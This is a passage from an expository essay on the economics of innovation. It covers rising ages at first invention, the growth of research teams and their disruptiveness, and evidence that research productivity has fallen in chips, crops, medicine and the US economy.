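These findings, together with the earlier doctorates that physicists received in this period, are good evidence that people start sooner when there is less to learn. They are less informative about how much of the century's overall trend is due to training. In the same data, each extra year of age at the highest degree is associated with an achievement only 0.3 years later. At that rate, a 4-year rise in the age at doctorate would delay achievements by little more than a year.

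The true effect could be larger, because some people receive their degrees late for reasons unrelated to how much they have to learn. The economist Ronald Coase, for example, received his doctorate at 41, after years of successful research. Jones and Weinberg do not claim to have identified the cause of the trend.

### Ordinary inventors

Nobel laureates are few and exceptional, so Jones also looked for a delay among ordinary American inventors. Because patents do not give inventors' dates of birth, he wrote a program that looked up their names and postal codes on AnyBirthday.com, a website that drew on public records. The program found a unique match for 56,281 of the 224,152 inventors with a known postal code.

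First patents were also hard to identify because the data include inventors' names only from 1975 onward. The first patent listed for a 50-year-old in 1976 could be that person's twentieth. Jones therefore counted only people who first appeared in the data after 1985 and were 25 to 35 at the time. That left 6,541 inventors, whose average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade, or about one year from 1985 to 1999.

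The trend barely changed when Jones allowed for team size and technical field. It was upward in 29 of 36 fields, but statistically significant in only 12 of them. There was no upward trend among people who first patented after age 35. That fits a delay caused by training, which should mainly affect people at the start of their careers.

However, the sample covers only about 7.5 percent of American inventors and is not representative. Patents list a postal code only when the inventor has not yet assigned the rights to an employer or anyone else, and corporations own about 80 percent of all patents. Whether the website had a person's date of birth probably also depended on local rules about driving records. Jones found the same upward trend in each category of patent owner, so the trend is less likely to result from the way the sample was selected.

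The same data support the prediction that inventors in deeper fields do not train for longer. The average age at first patent was about 29 or 30 in almost every field, from drugs to furniture. But these averages cover only people within a ten-year age range, so they can't differ much, which makes this a lenient test.

A much larger dataset shows a different trend in more recent years. Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman (2021), in *Invention and the Life Course*, searched online directories for the ages of all US residents who had received an American patent between 1976 and 2018, and found ages for about 1.5 million of them. Among inventors with more than one patent, the age at first patent had been falling over the last couple of decades.

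Some of the ages are wrong, since the directories often conflicted or listed someone else with the same name. Random errors would blur a trend but are unlikely to reverse it. Counting only people with at least two patents is a bigger concern. Someone who first patented in 2015 had three years to obtain a second, so the most recent newcomers in the data are people who patented again unusually quickly.

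Both studies could be right, because Jones's data end in 1999. The age at first patent may have risen until about then and fallen afterwards. But the two studies also cover different people. Jones left out everyone who started after 35, and late starts are common: according to Brandeis University's *The age of invention*, 22 percent of first-time filers in the larger dataset were over 50. (Some of them had probably patented before the records begin.)

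Kaltenberg and colleagues suggest two reasons for the fall. The patent office may have lowered its standards, which would let people get patents earlier. Teams have also grown, and everyone on a team gets credit, so a young inventor can get a first patent by contributing one part of a project. In that case the age at first patent no longer shows when people are ready to invent on their own. But teams were already growing while Jones's figures were rising, so larger teams cannot be the whole explanation.

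The Nobel record can't yet show what has happened since 2000. Bjørk finds that recent laureates waited an average of 22 years for their prizes, so most of the prizes for work done in 2010 are still to come. For now, the best evidence on inventors after 2000 suggests that their first patents came earlier in life, the opposite of what we'd expect if the burden of knowledge were growing.

### Other reasons for a later start

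Longer lives could lengthen training even if the amount to learn stayed the same. Suppose people expect 40 more years of equally productive work. Another year of study takes up one of those years, so it is worthwhile only if it raises their output in the remaining years by more than about 2.5 percent. If they expect 50 years, the gain needed falls to about 2 percent.

Jones doubts that longer lives explain much of the rise in age at great achievement. In 1900, ten-year-olds could already expect to live past 60, and few great achievements come after that age. And physicists' ages at achievement fell in the 1920s, although their lives did not become shorter.

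Credentials are harder to rule out as an explanation. Scientists may train for longer because they need a reputation to win grants. Jones replies that economists also came to make their great contributions later, although they seldom need large grants. This reply rests on only 53 economists, and it doesn't address employers who demand a doctorate just because so many applicants have one. The ordinary inventors are better evidence, because the patent office doesn't require a degree and the age at first patent rose even for patents that inventors had not assigned to any employer.

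Grant systems have delayed careers in American medical research. According to *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns*, researchers with doctorates received their first grant as lead investigator from the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder, at an average age of 34.3 in 1970 and 41.7 in 2004. *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (2017) reports that the share of lead investigators aged 36 or under fell from almost 18 percent in 1980 to about 3 percent in 2010.

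That is a rise of more than 7 years in just over three decades, while the age at great achievement took a century to rise by about as much. The knowledge a medical researcher needs is unlikely to have grown so suddenly, so competition for money and posts probably explains much of the increase. Competition can't explain the longer trend, which began decades before 1970 and also appears among inventors. Medicine is the field where the age at prize-winning work rose least, though much of the work done since grants started coming so late has yet to win prizes.

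The last possibility is that prizes have changed rather than careers. The average wait for a Nobel Prize grew from 10 years in the 1920s to about 25 in the 2000s, according to *From North American hegemony to global competition for scientific leadership*. In economics, *The Process and Dynamics of the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics, 1969-2026* (2026) finds that a person's chance of winning peaks at age 71 or 72. Longer waits don't directly affect Jones's results, which use the age at the time of the research. If anything, they should lower that age, because people who did their work late in life are less likely to live long enough to win.

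Committees might also have come to favour lifetime achievement, and so choose people whose important work came later. Jones gives two reasons to doubt this. Such a preference should have raised potential at older ages, where the model finds no change, and the inventors, whom no committee chose, show the same delay as the laureates. But when Jones fits the model to the 127 American inventors alone, the estimated delay of 9 years is too imprecise to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

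Neither reason fully addresses who gets credit for joint work. *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition* (2025) examines 683 papers behind Nobel Prizes awarded since 1905. The average number of authors per paper rose from 1.5 to 4.5, while the number of laureates per paper stayed at about 1.1, so the share of unrecognised contributors grew from 27 to 76 percent. If committees usually pick the senior member of a team, the recorded age at great achievement will rise as teams grow, even if the junior members are no older than before. Almanacs that name one inventor for each advance could have the same bias.

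## Why have research teams grown?

In the 1950s the average scientific paper had about two authors. By 2000 it had three or four, and the number has kept rising. According to the burden-of-knowledge theory, teams grow because each member masters less of the field. But expensive equipment, cheap communication and looser customs about who counts as an author could also have raised the number of authors per paper.

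### How much teams have grown

Data on team size cover 19.9 million papers published since 1955, from the Web of Science database of academic journals, and 2.1 million U.S. patents granted since 1975. In science and engineering, the mean number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 between 1955 and 2000, and teams grew in 170 of 171 subfields. Teams also grew in all 54 subfields of the social sciences and in 24 of 27 in the arts and humanities, though single authors still wrote more than 90 percent of arts and humanities papers.

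The table compares the late 1950s with the late 1990s. For history and philosophy, the earlier figures are from the late 1970s.

| Field | Papers by teams, % | Mean number of authors |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 57 → 87 | 2.0 → 4.4 |
| Physics | 49 → 85 | 1.7 → 4.1 |
| Mathematics | 19 → 57 | 1.2 → 1.8 |
| Psychology | 33 → 72 | 1.5 → 2.6 |
| Economics | 9 → 52 | 1.1 → 1.7 |
| Political science | 5 → 17 | 1.1 → 1.2 |
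| History | 5 → 7 | 1.1 → 1.1 |
| Philosophy | 5 → 5 | 1.1 → 1.1 |

Equipment can't be the main reason for the general growth in teams, because teams also grew in fields that need little of it. Teams wrote 17.5 percent of social science papers in 1955 and 51.5 percent in 2000, although few social scientists need a laboratory. Mathematicians need even less equipment, and they also went from working mostly alone to working mostly in teams. Equipment may still contribute to the trend, since among the social sciences, team size grew most in psychology, which is the closest to laboratory work, and least in political science.

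Papers by teams also receive more citations than papers by single authors, and their advantage has grown. In science and engineering, they received 1.7 times as many in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. Growth in team size does not fully explain this increase, because the advantage also grew for papers with exactly two authors, from 1.30 times as many citations in the 1950s to 1.74 times in the 1990s. Excluding self-citations reduces the advantage by only 5 to 10 percent.

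The shift from solo authors to teams was greatest among the most cited papers in science. In the 1950s, a single author was more likely than a team to write one of these papers. By the late 1990s, a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations.

Team papers receive about twice as many citations as solo papers. This gives researchers a good reason to collaborate, but it doesn't prove that teamwork improves research. Able scientists may attract more collaborators, and each additional author has colleagues who might cite the paper. Teams also receive fewer citations per author than solo researchers do, because three or four people share the total.

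### Fewer patents per inventor

Patents show the same trend. Jones finds that the mean number of inventors per patent rose 32 percent, from 1.70 in 1975 to 2.25 at the end of the 1990s. The number rose in all 36 technical categories, most slowly in clothing and textiles and fastest in organic compounds.

Larger teams reduce the number of patents per inventor unless each person takes part in more of them:

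patents per inventor = patents each inventor joins ÷ inventors per patent

If 1,000 inventors each join one patent a year, they produce 588 patents in teams averaging 1.70 people and 444 in teams averaging 2.25, which is 24 percent fewer. It is reasonable to assume that inventors joined patents at a constant rate over this period, because the time between an inventor's successive applications showed no decisive trend.

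Jones uses this effect to explain a well-known puzzle, why the number of patents per American research worker fell by about half after 1975. Jones calls the fall roughly consistent with the growth of teams. American teams grew faster than the average, by about 17 percent a decade, but that would lower patents per inventor by only about a third. Other causes must have reduced what was left by a quarter. One possibility Jones mentions is that more researchers moved into basic science, where there is little to patent.

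Judging by citations, team patents seem to be worth only a little more than solo patents, not enough to make up for the lower number of patents per inventor. In the early 1990s, they received between 4 and 25 percent more citations than solo patents, depending on the field, but had at least twice as many inventors. However, citations are a poor measure of value, and some of these inventions may have been impossible for one person.

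### Have inventors become more specialised?

The growth of teams supports the burden-of-knowledge theory only if team members have also become more specialized. Jones measured specialization by how often inventors switched technical fields between consecutive patents. He counted only people who invented alone, because a specialist can appear to switch fields by doing the same job on different teams. Solo inventors switched between the patent office's 414 classes about 53 percent of the time, and this share fell by about 6 percent (3 percentage points) per decade. It fell in 34 of the 36 broader categories, although the decline was statistically significant in only 20.

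Selection could explain some of this decline. Someone who wants to try an unfamiliar field may now look for a partner who knows it, and so no longer count as a solo inventor. The remaining solo inventors would switch fields less often even if nobody's expertise had narrowed.

Jones also tested whether teams are larger where there is more to know, which he measured by the size of a patent's citation tree, made up of the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents with larger trees had larger teams. Among those with the largest trees, a one-standard-deviation increase in tree size went with about one additional inventor. Large teams cited slightly fewer patents directly, so their larger trees did not come from citing more. But the citation data start in 1975, so a large tree may indicate a field that has been busy recently instead of one where newcomers have a lot to learn.

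The collapse of the Soviet Union provided something closer to an experiment. Soviet mathematicians had done much work that was little known in the West, and after 1990 it suddenly became available. This moved the frontier outward, mainly in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, found that teams grew more in those subfields than in the rest of mathematics. An earlier version of the study, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, also found that researchers in those subfields cited more Soviet work and became more specialised.

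This is the best evidence that a growing burden of knowledge makes teams larger. Equipment hardly matters in theoretical mathematics, and cheaper communication or new authorship customs should have affected all its subfields about equally. However, Soviet mathematicians came to western universities along with their ideas. New colleagues can lead to new collaborations, and tougher competition for posts can push people to specialise, even if they have no more to learn. We also can't infer from a single episode how much of the growth in team size elsewhere has the same cause.

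More recent data fit the theory less well. In *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) sampled about 48,000 articles from six fields and estimated that teams grew by 37 percent between 2010 and 2022. They also measured the breadth of topics in the earlier publications of about 1,300 authors. On a scale from 0 to 1, this breadth rose by about 0.02, too little to distinguish from no change. The range of topics in the articles themselves narrowed slightly.

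According to Jones's model, if ideas became slightly narrower and people did not, teams should have shrunk a little. Teams grew instead, so either something else made them grow in these years or the measure of breadth is wrong. The measure may well be wrong, because it includes papers that people wrote in teams. A statistician who runs the same kind of analysis for cancer researchers and climate scientists looks broad by this measure. Jones avoided this problem by studying only solo inventors.

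### Other reasons for larger teams

Cheaper communication doesn't explain the twentieth-century growth in teams well, because teams were growing long before email. If falling communication costs had been the main cause, collaboration between distant colleagues should have grown most. Chen, Qiao and Zhang (2025), in *Over a Century of Economics Research Collaboration*, studied nearly 500,000 publications and working papers by economists since 1886. The number of authors per paper rose, but collaboration between institutions declined in the twentieth century and increased only in the twenty-first. Cheaper communication may explain some of the recent growth that Nee and colleagues found, but historians and philosophers also have email and still mostly write alone.

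Changing authorship customs could lengthen author lists without changing how people work. A laboratory head or technician who would once only have been thanked may now be listed as an author. *Do more heads imply better performance?* (2026) points out that not all authors help to conceive a paper's ideas, so author counts overstate the number of thinkers. Changing customs probably explain much of the growth in medicine and particle physics, where some author lists are enormous. They are a less plausible explanation for patents, because American law counts people as inventors only if they contributed to the conception of the invention. Teams also grew in mathematics and economics, where authorship customs are quite different from those in medicine.

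The number of researchers has also grown, which makes it easier to find a partner and divide the work. But within science and engineering, a doubling of the number of researchers in a subfield was associated with teams only about 2 percent larger. At that rate, the growth in the number of researchers accounts for less than a tenth of the growth in team size.

Employers may have contributed more to the growth of teams than grant rules did. Jones finds that the trend toward larger teams was strongest for patents owned by American organisations outside government, most of which are companies. Teams on these patents grew by 0.039 inventors a year, while the trend was nearly flat, at about 0.005, for patents whose inventors had not assigned the rights to anyone. Public funders might favour large projects, and universities might reward people for joining them, but grant rules can't explain why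 teams grew among corporate inventors.

If knowledge had deepened equally for everyone, independent inventors should have needed partners just as much as inventors at firms. They may work on simpler inventions, or they may need partners but have trouble finding them. The second possibility fits Kim, Olmstead-Rumsey and Wang's argument that firms play a fundamental part in the rise of teams because their boundaries limit who can work together. The burden of knowledge could create the need for teams, while employers determine how easily people can form them.

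### Do large teams work faster?

Jones finds that inventors in larger teams apply for their next patent only slightly sooner. The average interval between applications is roughly nine months, and each additional team member is associated with an interval four to six days shorter. This doesn't show that large teams finish projects sooner, because someone who works on four two-year projects with staggered start dates can apply for a patent every six months.

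*Synergy, not size* (2025) weighs the gains from additional members against the effort of coordinating them and finds a best team size in some disciplines, including physics and philosophy, but not in all. When success means citations, the best size can be very large. *The Intertwined Rise of Collaboration Scale, Reference Diversity, and Breakthrough Potential* (2025) finds that papers with 31 to 100 authors have the greatest impact and that papers with more authors have less. Neither result measures how long the research took.

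### Do small teams produce more new ideas?

Larger teams might finish more work but open up fewer new directions. Wu, Wang and Evans studied this using the disruption index, which is high when later work cites a paper but not its predecessors, and low when it cites both. The 2017 version of their study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, covers more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The published version, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), covers more than 65 million.

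The disruption index fell steadily with team size. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 percent by citations, but 72 percent more likely to write one in the top 5 percent by disruption. Small teams drew more on old and neglected work than large teams, which built on recent successes.

Part of this difference arises because scientists vary in the kind of research they do. When Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientists in teams of different sizes, and controlled for subject, nearly two thirds of the difference remained. Team size may not cause all of the rest, because the same person may choose partners for a safe project and work alone on an unusual one. Funding may also affect what small teams do, since those with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams.

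Two papers from October 2026 disagree about whether the pattern is real. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) argue that large teams score badly mainly because they cite more papers, which automatically lowers the index. When they randomly deleted references until papers by teams of every size had similar numbers of references, the pattern reversed. It also reversed on a new measure that compares each paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. The mean score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

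In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) reply that the new measure gives high scores to work that is important rather than disruptive. Their example is a Nobel-winning 1995 experiment that created a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, from sodium atoms. Another group had just done the same with rubidium, and later papers usually cite the two together. The sodium paper scores −0.55 on the original index and +0.61 on the new measure. They also compared papers with equal numbers of references and found that papers by teams, especially teams of ten or more, were still more likely than single-author papers to be among the 5 percent that most strongly developed earlier work.

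The example is a good reason to doubt the new measure, but the reply doesn't fully support the claim that small teams disrupt more. Large teams could write more of the papers at both ends of the scale, and the comparison with equal reference lists covers only the developmental end. The question is still open for scientific papers, and neither side retested patents, which are closer to technological innovation and for which the original study found a smaller decline.

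### Can a team replace one broad expert?

In Jones's model, partners help narrow experts carry out their ideas but do not make them more inventive. If a group of specialists could combine their knowledge as well as one person with broad expertise can, specialisation would do much less harm.

Wu and colleagues looked for papers that combined work from journals rarely cited together. Larger teams made more such combinations until they reached eight to ten members. Beyond that size they made fewer, and the largest teams made fewer than single authors did. This is some evidence that distant ideas are more likely to be combined when a few people know both fields than when many people each know only one.

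Nee and colleagues find less benefit from individual breadth. Authors with one standard deviation more experience in a paper's subfield received about 8 percent more citations for it, after allowing for team size and other differences. The estimate for breadth was about 2 percent, and the true effect could easily be zero. However, citations to a finished paper don't measure how many ideas its authors had, or how many they missed because they knew too little about other fields.

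A team's makeup may also matter as much as its size. Kamal and Baten (2025), in *Beginner's Charm*, studied 29 million articles and found that teams with a larger share of first-time authors scored higher on the disruption index, in every decade and discipline. Large teams made up mostly of beginners scored nearly as high as small ones. This seems to fit poorly with the burden-of-knowledge theory, since beginners have had the least time to learn.

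The correlation between the share of beginners and disruption is weak, though, at 0.11, so differences in that share account for only about 1 percent of the variation in disruption. If beginners cite fewer papers, the scores may also suffer from the problem that Huang and Xie describe. But Kamal and Baten found that beginners also cited more unusual combinations of journals, a measure that doesn't depend on what later papers cite. Beginners may be more willing to try such combinations, or their supervisors may give them the riskier projects.

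## How much research does it take to keep progress steady?

Larger teams put more effort into each paper or patent, but papers and patents vary too much in value to show whether progress itself takes more research. Economists can instead choose a result that people care about, such as corn yields, and measure how much research it took to keep that result improving. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; final version published 2020) does this for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole American economy. Its co-author Charles Jones is not the Benjamin Jones who developed the theory of the burden of knowledge.

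### Dividing growth by effort

The method uses a single identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective researchers

Nobody can observe research productivity directly, so the study measures the growth rate and divides it by the number of effective researchers.

Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant. In these models, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever, and permanently doubling their number would permanently double the growth rate. The study tests this assumption.

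The study converts research spending into effective researchers by dividing it by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is not a headcount, because laboratories also buy equipment and materials. In an example from Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, scientists earn $20,000 in 1950 and $80,000 in 2000. An industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950 and $80 million in 2000 therefore has 1,000 effective researchers in both years. Adjusting only for inflation would make research effort appear to grow whenever wages rose faster than prices, even if the budget could hire no more people.

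### Computer chips

According to Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is a growth rate of 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. Bloom and colleagues treat this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. To measure research effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, they used patents to estimate how much research spending went to semiconductors.

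Effort rose 18-fold. If effort in 1971 counts as 1, research productivity fell from 35 (35 ÷ 1) to 1.9 (35 ÷ 18). It fell 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years.

The size of the fall depends on whose research is included. Counting only the semiconductor share of every firm's spending gives an 8-fold fall, while a broader measure gives a 26-fold fall. Counting Intel's spending alone would give a 347-fold fall, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company.

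Density is also only one way to improve a chip. Clancy cites an objection by Kressel, another contributor to the OECD's collection, that much research now goes into energy efficiency and other improvements. Some of the extra effort therefore produced progress that transistor counts leave out. The published article also uses a broader measure, the total factor productivity of the semiconductor industry. Bui's *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2025), a set of slides on the article, reports that research productivity by this measure fell by a factor of 5 to 13 between 1975 and 2011, which is less than 18 but still a large decline.

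### Crops, drugs and years of life

The table gives the main results from the 2017 version. The crop figures count only research on better seeds, and the disease figures measure research effort by the number of clinical trials.

| Case | Period | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | Change in research productivity, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | −6.8 |
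| Corn | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | −9.9 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | −7.3 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 3.8-fold | −3.4 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | −6.1 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | −3.5 |
| Cancer, all types | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 4.8-fold | −5.1 |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold | −10.1 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | −7.2 |
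| Firms' sales | three decades from 1980 on | 3.8-fold | 9.2-fold | −11.1 |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | −5.1 |

Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 percent a year. Counting research on pesticides and herbicides along with research on seeds makes the declines in research productivity much smaller. The decline for corn shrinks from 52-fold to 12-fold, and research productivity for cotton rises by 1.3 percent a year. The broader measure seems fairer, because pests affect yields too. Even by that measure, research productivity fell at least 3.8-fold for the three crops other than cotton.

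For drugs, the study uses the number of new drugs that the Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator, approves each year. Research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007 but then partly recovered. A count of approvals gives a major cure the same weight as a drug that hardly improves on existing ones, so Bloom and colleagues also measured the years of life that medical progress saved:

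years saved per person = share of deaths from the disease × years lost per death × percentage fall in its death rate

Suppose a disease causes 20 percent of deaths and shortens each victim's life by 10 years. If its death rate falls by 2 percent, the gain is 0.2 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.04 years of life per person, or 40 years per 1,000 people.

Spending on each disease was hard to find, so the study measures research effort by the number of scientific publications about the disease, counting either all of them or only those that report clinical trials. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over 1 year by 2006. However, research productivity in cancer had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, which suggests that ideas in a field can become easier to find before they become harder.

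Publication counts may exaggerate how much research effort has grown, because scientists may now write more papers about the same amount of work. The result for cancer as a whole also depends heavily on which publications are counted, since research productivity fell 4.8-fold per trial but only 1.2-fold per publication. The declines for breast cancer and heart disease are more robust, at 8-fold and 5-fold even when all publications are counted.

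### Firms and the whole economy

The study also follows American companies listed on the stock market since 1980. It measures progress by the growth of their sales, market value, employment or sales per worker, averaged over each decade. For the 469 firms with sales data in three decades, research productivity fell by about 11 percent a year, and it rose in only 12 percent of the firms.

This evidence has a weakness despite the large sample. Young firms often grow quickly and then slow down as they mature, regardless of the supply of ideas. A study that follows the same firms for decades could therefore show falling research productivity even if each new generation of firms did as well as the last. Clancy reports that Boeing and Hünermund found similar declines among firms in China and Germany, but they used the same measures, so their results may have the same problem. Sales and profits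 can also grow when a firm sells the same technology in a larger market.

For the American economy, the measure of progress is total factor productivity, and the measure of effort is investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films. Effort grew by 4.3 percent a year while research productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year, so growth in total factor productivity slowed by a factor of just under two. The rest of the 41-fold decline in research productivity comes from the rise in effort.

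At this rate, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country would have to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant.

Total factor productivity is a crude measure, but errors in it are unlikely to explain the result. Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020) suggests that official output may miss the value of free internet services. But to keep research productivity constant, true growth would have had to rise 23-fold along with effort. Growth that started at 1.5 percent a year would now be about 35 percent, so an error of a percentage point or two would make little difference.

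### When each advance makes the next one harder

Bloom and colleagues interpret these results with an equation in which research productivity falls as technology improves. With letters that differ from those in the burden-of-knowledge model, it is

growth rate of A = c × A^(−h) × S

where A is the level of technology, S is the number of effective researchers and c is a constant. The exponent h measures how quickly further percentage growth becomes harder. If h is 0, research productivity never changes. If h is 1, a doubling of technology halves it, and if h is 2, a doubling cuts it to a quarter.

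The study estimates h by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of technology. For chips this is 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.2, and for the American economy it is 5.1 ÷ 1.5, or 3.4. The equation implies that after technology doubles, the same percentage growth takes 2^h times as many researchers. The last column of the next table shows this multiple.

| Field | h | Researchers needed after technology doubles (before = 1) |
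|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Firms' sales | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Cotton, seed research | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| US economy | 3.4 | 11 |
| Soybeans, seed research | 6.3 | 79 |
| Wheat, seed research | 6.8 | 111 |
| Corn, seed research | 7.2 | 147 |

With research on crop protection included, h is between 3.7 and 4.5 for soybeans, wheat and corn, and −0.9 for cotton.

Chips have the lowest h in the table, although research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole. Each doubling of density made the next one only slightly harder, but there were more than 20 doublings. The industry kept up this pace because demand for better chips justified ever larger research budgets.

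For growth to stay constant, the number of researchers must rise just fast enough to offset the fall in research productivity:

growth rate of A = growth rate of S ÷ h

With h at 3.4, technological growth of 1.5 percent a year requires the number of effective researchers to grow by 5.1 percent a year. If their number grew by only 1 percent a year, growth would eventually settle at about 0.3 percent. If their number stopped growing altogether, technology would still improve, but its growth rate would keep falling, from 1.5 to 0.75 percent in about 20 years and to 0.5 percent in about 40.

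### Is constant percentage growth a fair test?

In *Should-Read* (2017), the economist Brad DeLong agreed that ideas were getting harder to find by the study's definition, but asked "why should that be the benchmark?" Perhaps we should expect a fixed number of researchers to add only a fixed amount to technology each year.

Clancy uses corn to show what is at stake. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields climbed from about 100 to 150 bushels, the same yearly gain shrank from 1.5 to 1 percent. Ideas became harder to find if the benchmark is percentage growth, but not if it is the number of bushels. (This example uses all agricultural research, while the 23-fold rise in the table is for research on corn seeds since 1969.)

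Bloom and colleagues chose percentages in order to test growth models that use them. They concede that a more accurate title for the study might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

Using percentages also makes the trend in research productivity depend less on the units. Counting the transistors along one edge of a chip instead of on its whole surface gives a number that grows half as fast, but research productivity still falls by 6.8 percent a year. The value of h changes from 0.2 to 0.4, however, so comparing h between fields that use different measures is not very meaningful.

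We can use the equation to check which results depend on the benchmark. A fixed number of researchers adds the same absolute amount every year when h is 1, less each year when h is above 1, and more each year when h is below 1. For chips, h is far below 1. The number of transistors that the industry added to a chip doubled every two years, while the number of researchers took about ten years to double, so each researcher added far more transistors in 2014 than in 1971. DeLong's question therefore matters most for chips, the study's best-known example.

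The estimates for the American economy and most of those for crops are well above 1, so ideas became harder to find there by either benchmark. The estimates for firms range from 0.9 to 1.8, depending on how growth is measured, and are too close to 1 for a clear answer. For medicine, the study compares research effort with the number of drugs approved or years of life saved, rather than with percentage growth, because life expectancy has tended to rise by a steady number of years per decade. Research productivity still falls on these measures.

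Newer work supports the view that we should not expect steady percentage growth. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) finds that total factor productivity rises by roughly constant amounts, though the size of the yearly gain changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) statistically compares growth by constant amounts with growth by constant percentages in the United States. The data favour constant amounts, even under the starting assumption that this pattern is unlikely.

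If this is right, a falling percentage growth rate is unsurprising. But it doesn't show that research is as productive as before. Research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s. If the yearly gain in productivity stayed the same size, each effective researcher contributes one twenty-third as much to it as in the 1930s.

### Counting researchers and duplicated work

Dividing research spending by a wage could exaggerate the growth in research effort. As more people attend university, the average graduate may become less able, so graduates' average pay would rise more slowly than the pay of researchers of a given ability. Dividing by average graduate pay would then overstate how many researchers a budget could hire. Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculations with output per person in place of the wage and found similar results.

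The published article includes a more direct check. Bui reports that in census data on American manufacturers, research productivity falls by 7.8 percent a year with the usual measure of effort, which converts spending into researchers, and by 6.0 percent with a count of scientists. The conversion seems to affect the size of the decline more than whether there is one.

One could also measure effort by the share of national income spent on research. Conversable Economist notes that this share has stayed at about 2.5 percent in the United States for decades, so by this measure effort hasn't grown. The share would be a reasonable measure if a larger economy had proportionally more products to improve, because the number of researchers per product might then stay the same. This possibility is one reason to study single products. Research on corn seeds alone grew 23-fold, so the effort did not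 simply spread over more crops.

Duplication is a further complication. If two laboratories race to make the same discovery, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of new ideas. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes a version of the equation that allows for this:

growth rate of A = c × A^(−h) × S^λ

Doubling the number of researchers doubles growth at a given level of technology if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.7 if λ is 0.75. Duplication, which λ measures, depends on how many people do research at the same time, while h depends on how much they and their predecessors have already achieved. Spreading the same research over more years would therefore reduce duplication but wouldn't make the remaining ideas easier to find.

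With λ at 0.75, Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity halves every 17 years in the American economy instead of every 13, and every 14 years in chips instead of every 10. Cancer research productivity per publication is the only measure that switches from falling to rising, growing by 0.4 percent a year. Duplication could explain the whole decline in chips only if λ were zero, which would mean that 18 times as many researchers achieved no more than the original number would have.

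### Were the cases well chosen?

Chips, corn and heart disease all have decades of good data, so they are established fields. Bui asks whether research productivity might be rising in newer fields such as gene editing or AI. This is plausible, since productivity in cancer research rose early on. A sample of mature technologies would miss the years when progress was becoming easier.

Clancy describes a similar objection by Guzey and Rischel, who argue that technological progress consists mainly of creating new kinds of technology. Breeding faster horses may have become very hard, but people invented cars instead. Research on each technology could then have diminishing returns while research as a whole remained as productive as ever.

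This objection applies less to the medical figures, because years of life saved include the benefits of new treatments as well as improvements to old ones. It also applies less to the figures for the whole economy, which in principle include the benefits of every new technology. Productivity growth did not rise along with research effort, as it should have if people had moved quickly enough from exhausted fields to new ones.

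Bloom and colleagues acknowledge one remaining gap in their argument. All the additional research might have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number of people invented new ones at a constant rate. They consider this unlikely, since a growing population should also supply more people to invent new products. The evidence that established fields need more research to keep progress steady is strong, but the evidence that new fields have not made up for this depends largely on total factor productivity, which reflects much besides technology.

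### Why research productivity may have fallen

The results fit the burden of knowledge and fishing out equally well, because both would make h larger. In Benjamin Jones's growth formula, h corresponds to the denominator, 1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε). Fishing out increases the denominator by lowering χ, and a growing burden of knowledge increases it by raising δ. The two imaginary economies described earlier, one with fishing out and one with a fast-growing burden, both have an h of 1.5.

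Research productivity could also have fallen for reasons other than ideas becoming harder to find. Established firms may do more research to defend their market position, and companies have retreated from basic science. Clancy also points to the ageing of the scientific workforce and the pressure on scientists to collect citations. Firms may also have become worse at turning ideas into growth. Critics, including one in the magazine Asterisk, examine this possibility by counting patents per unit of research spending.

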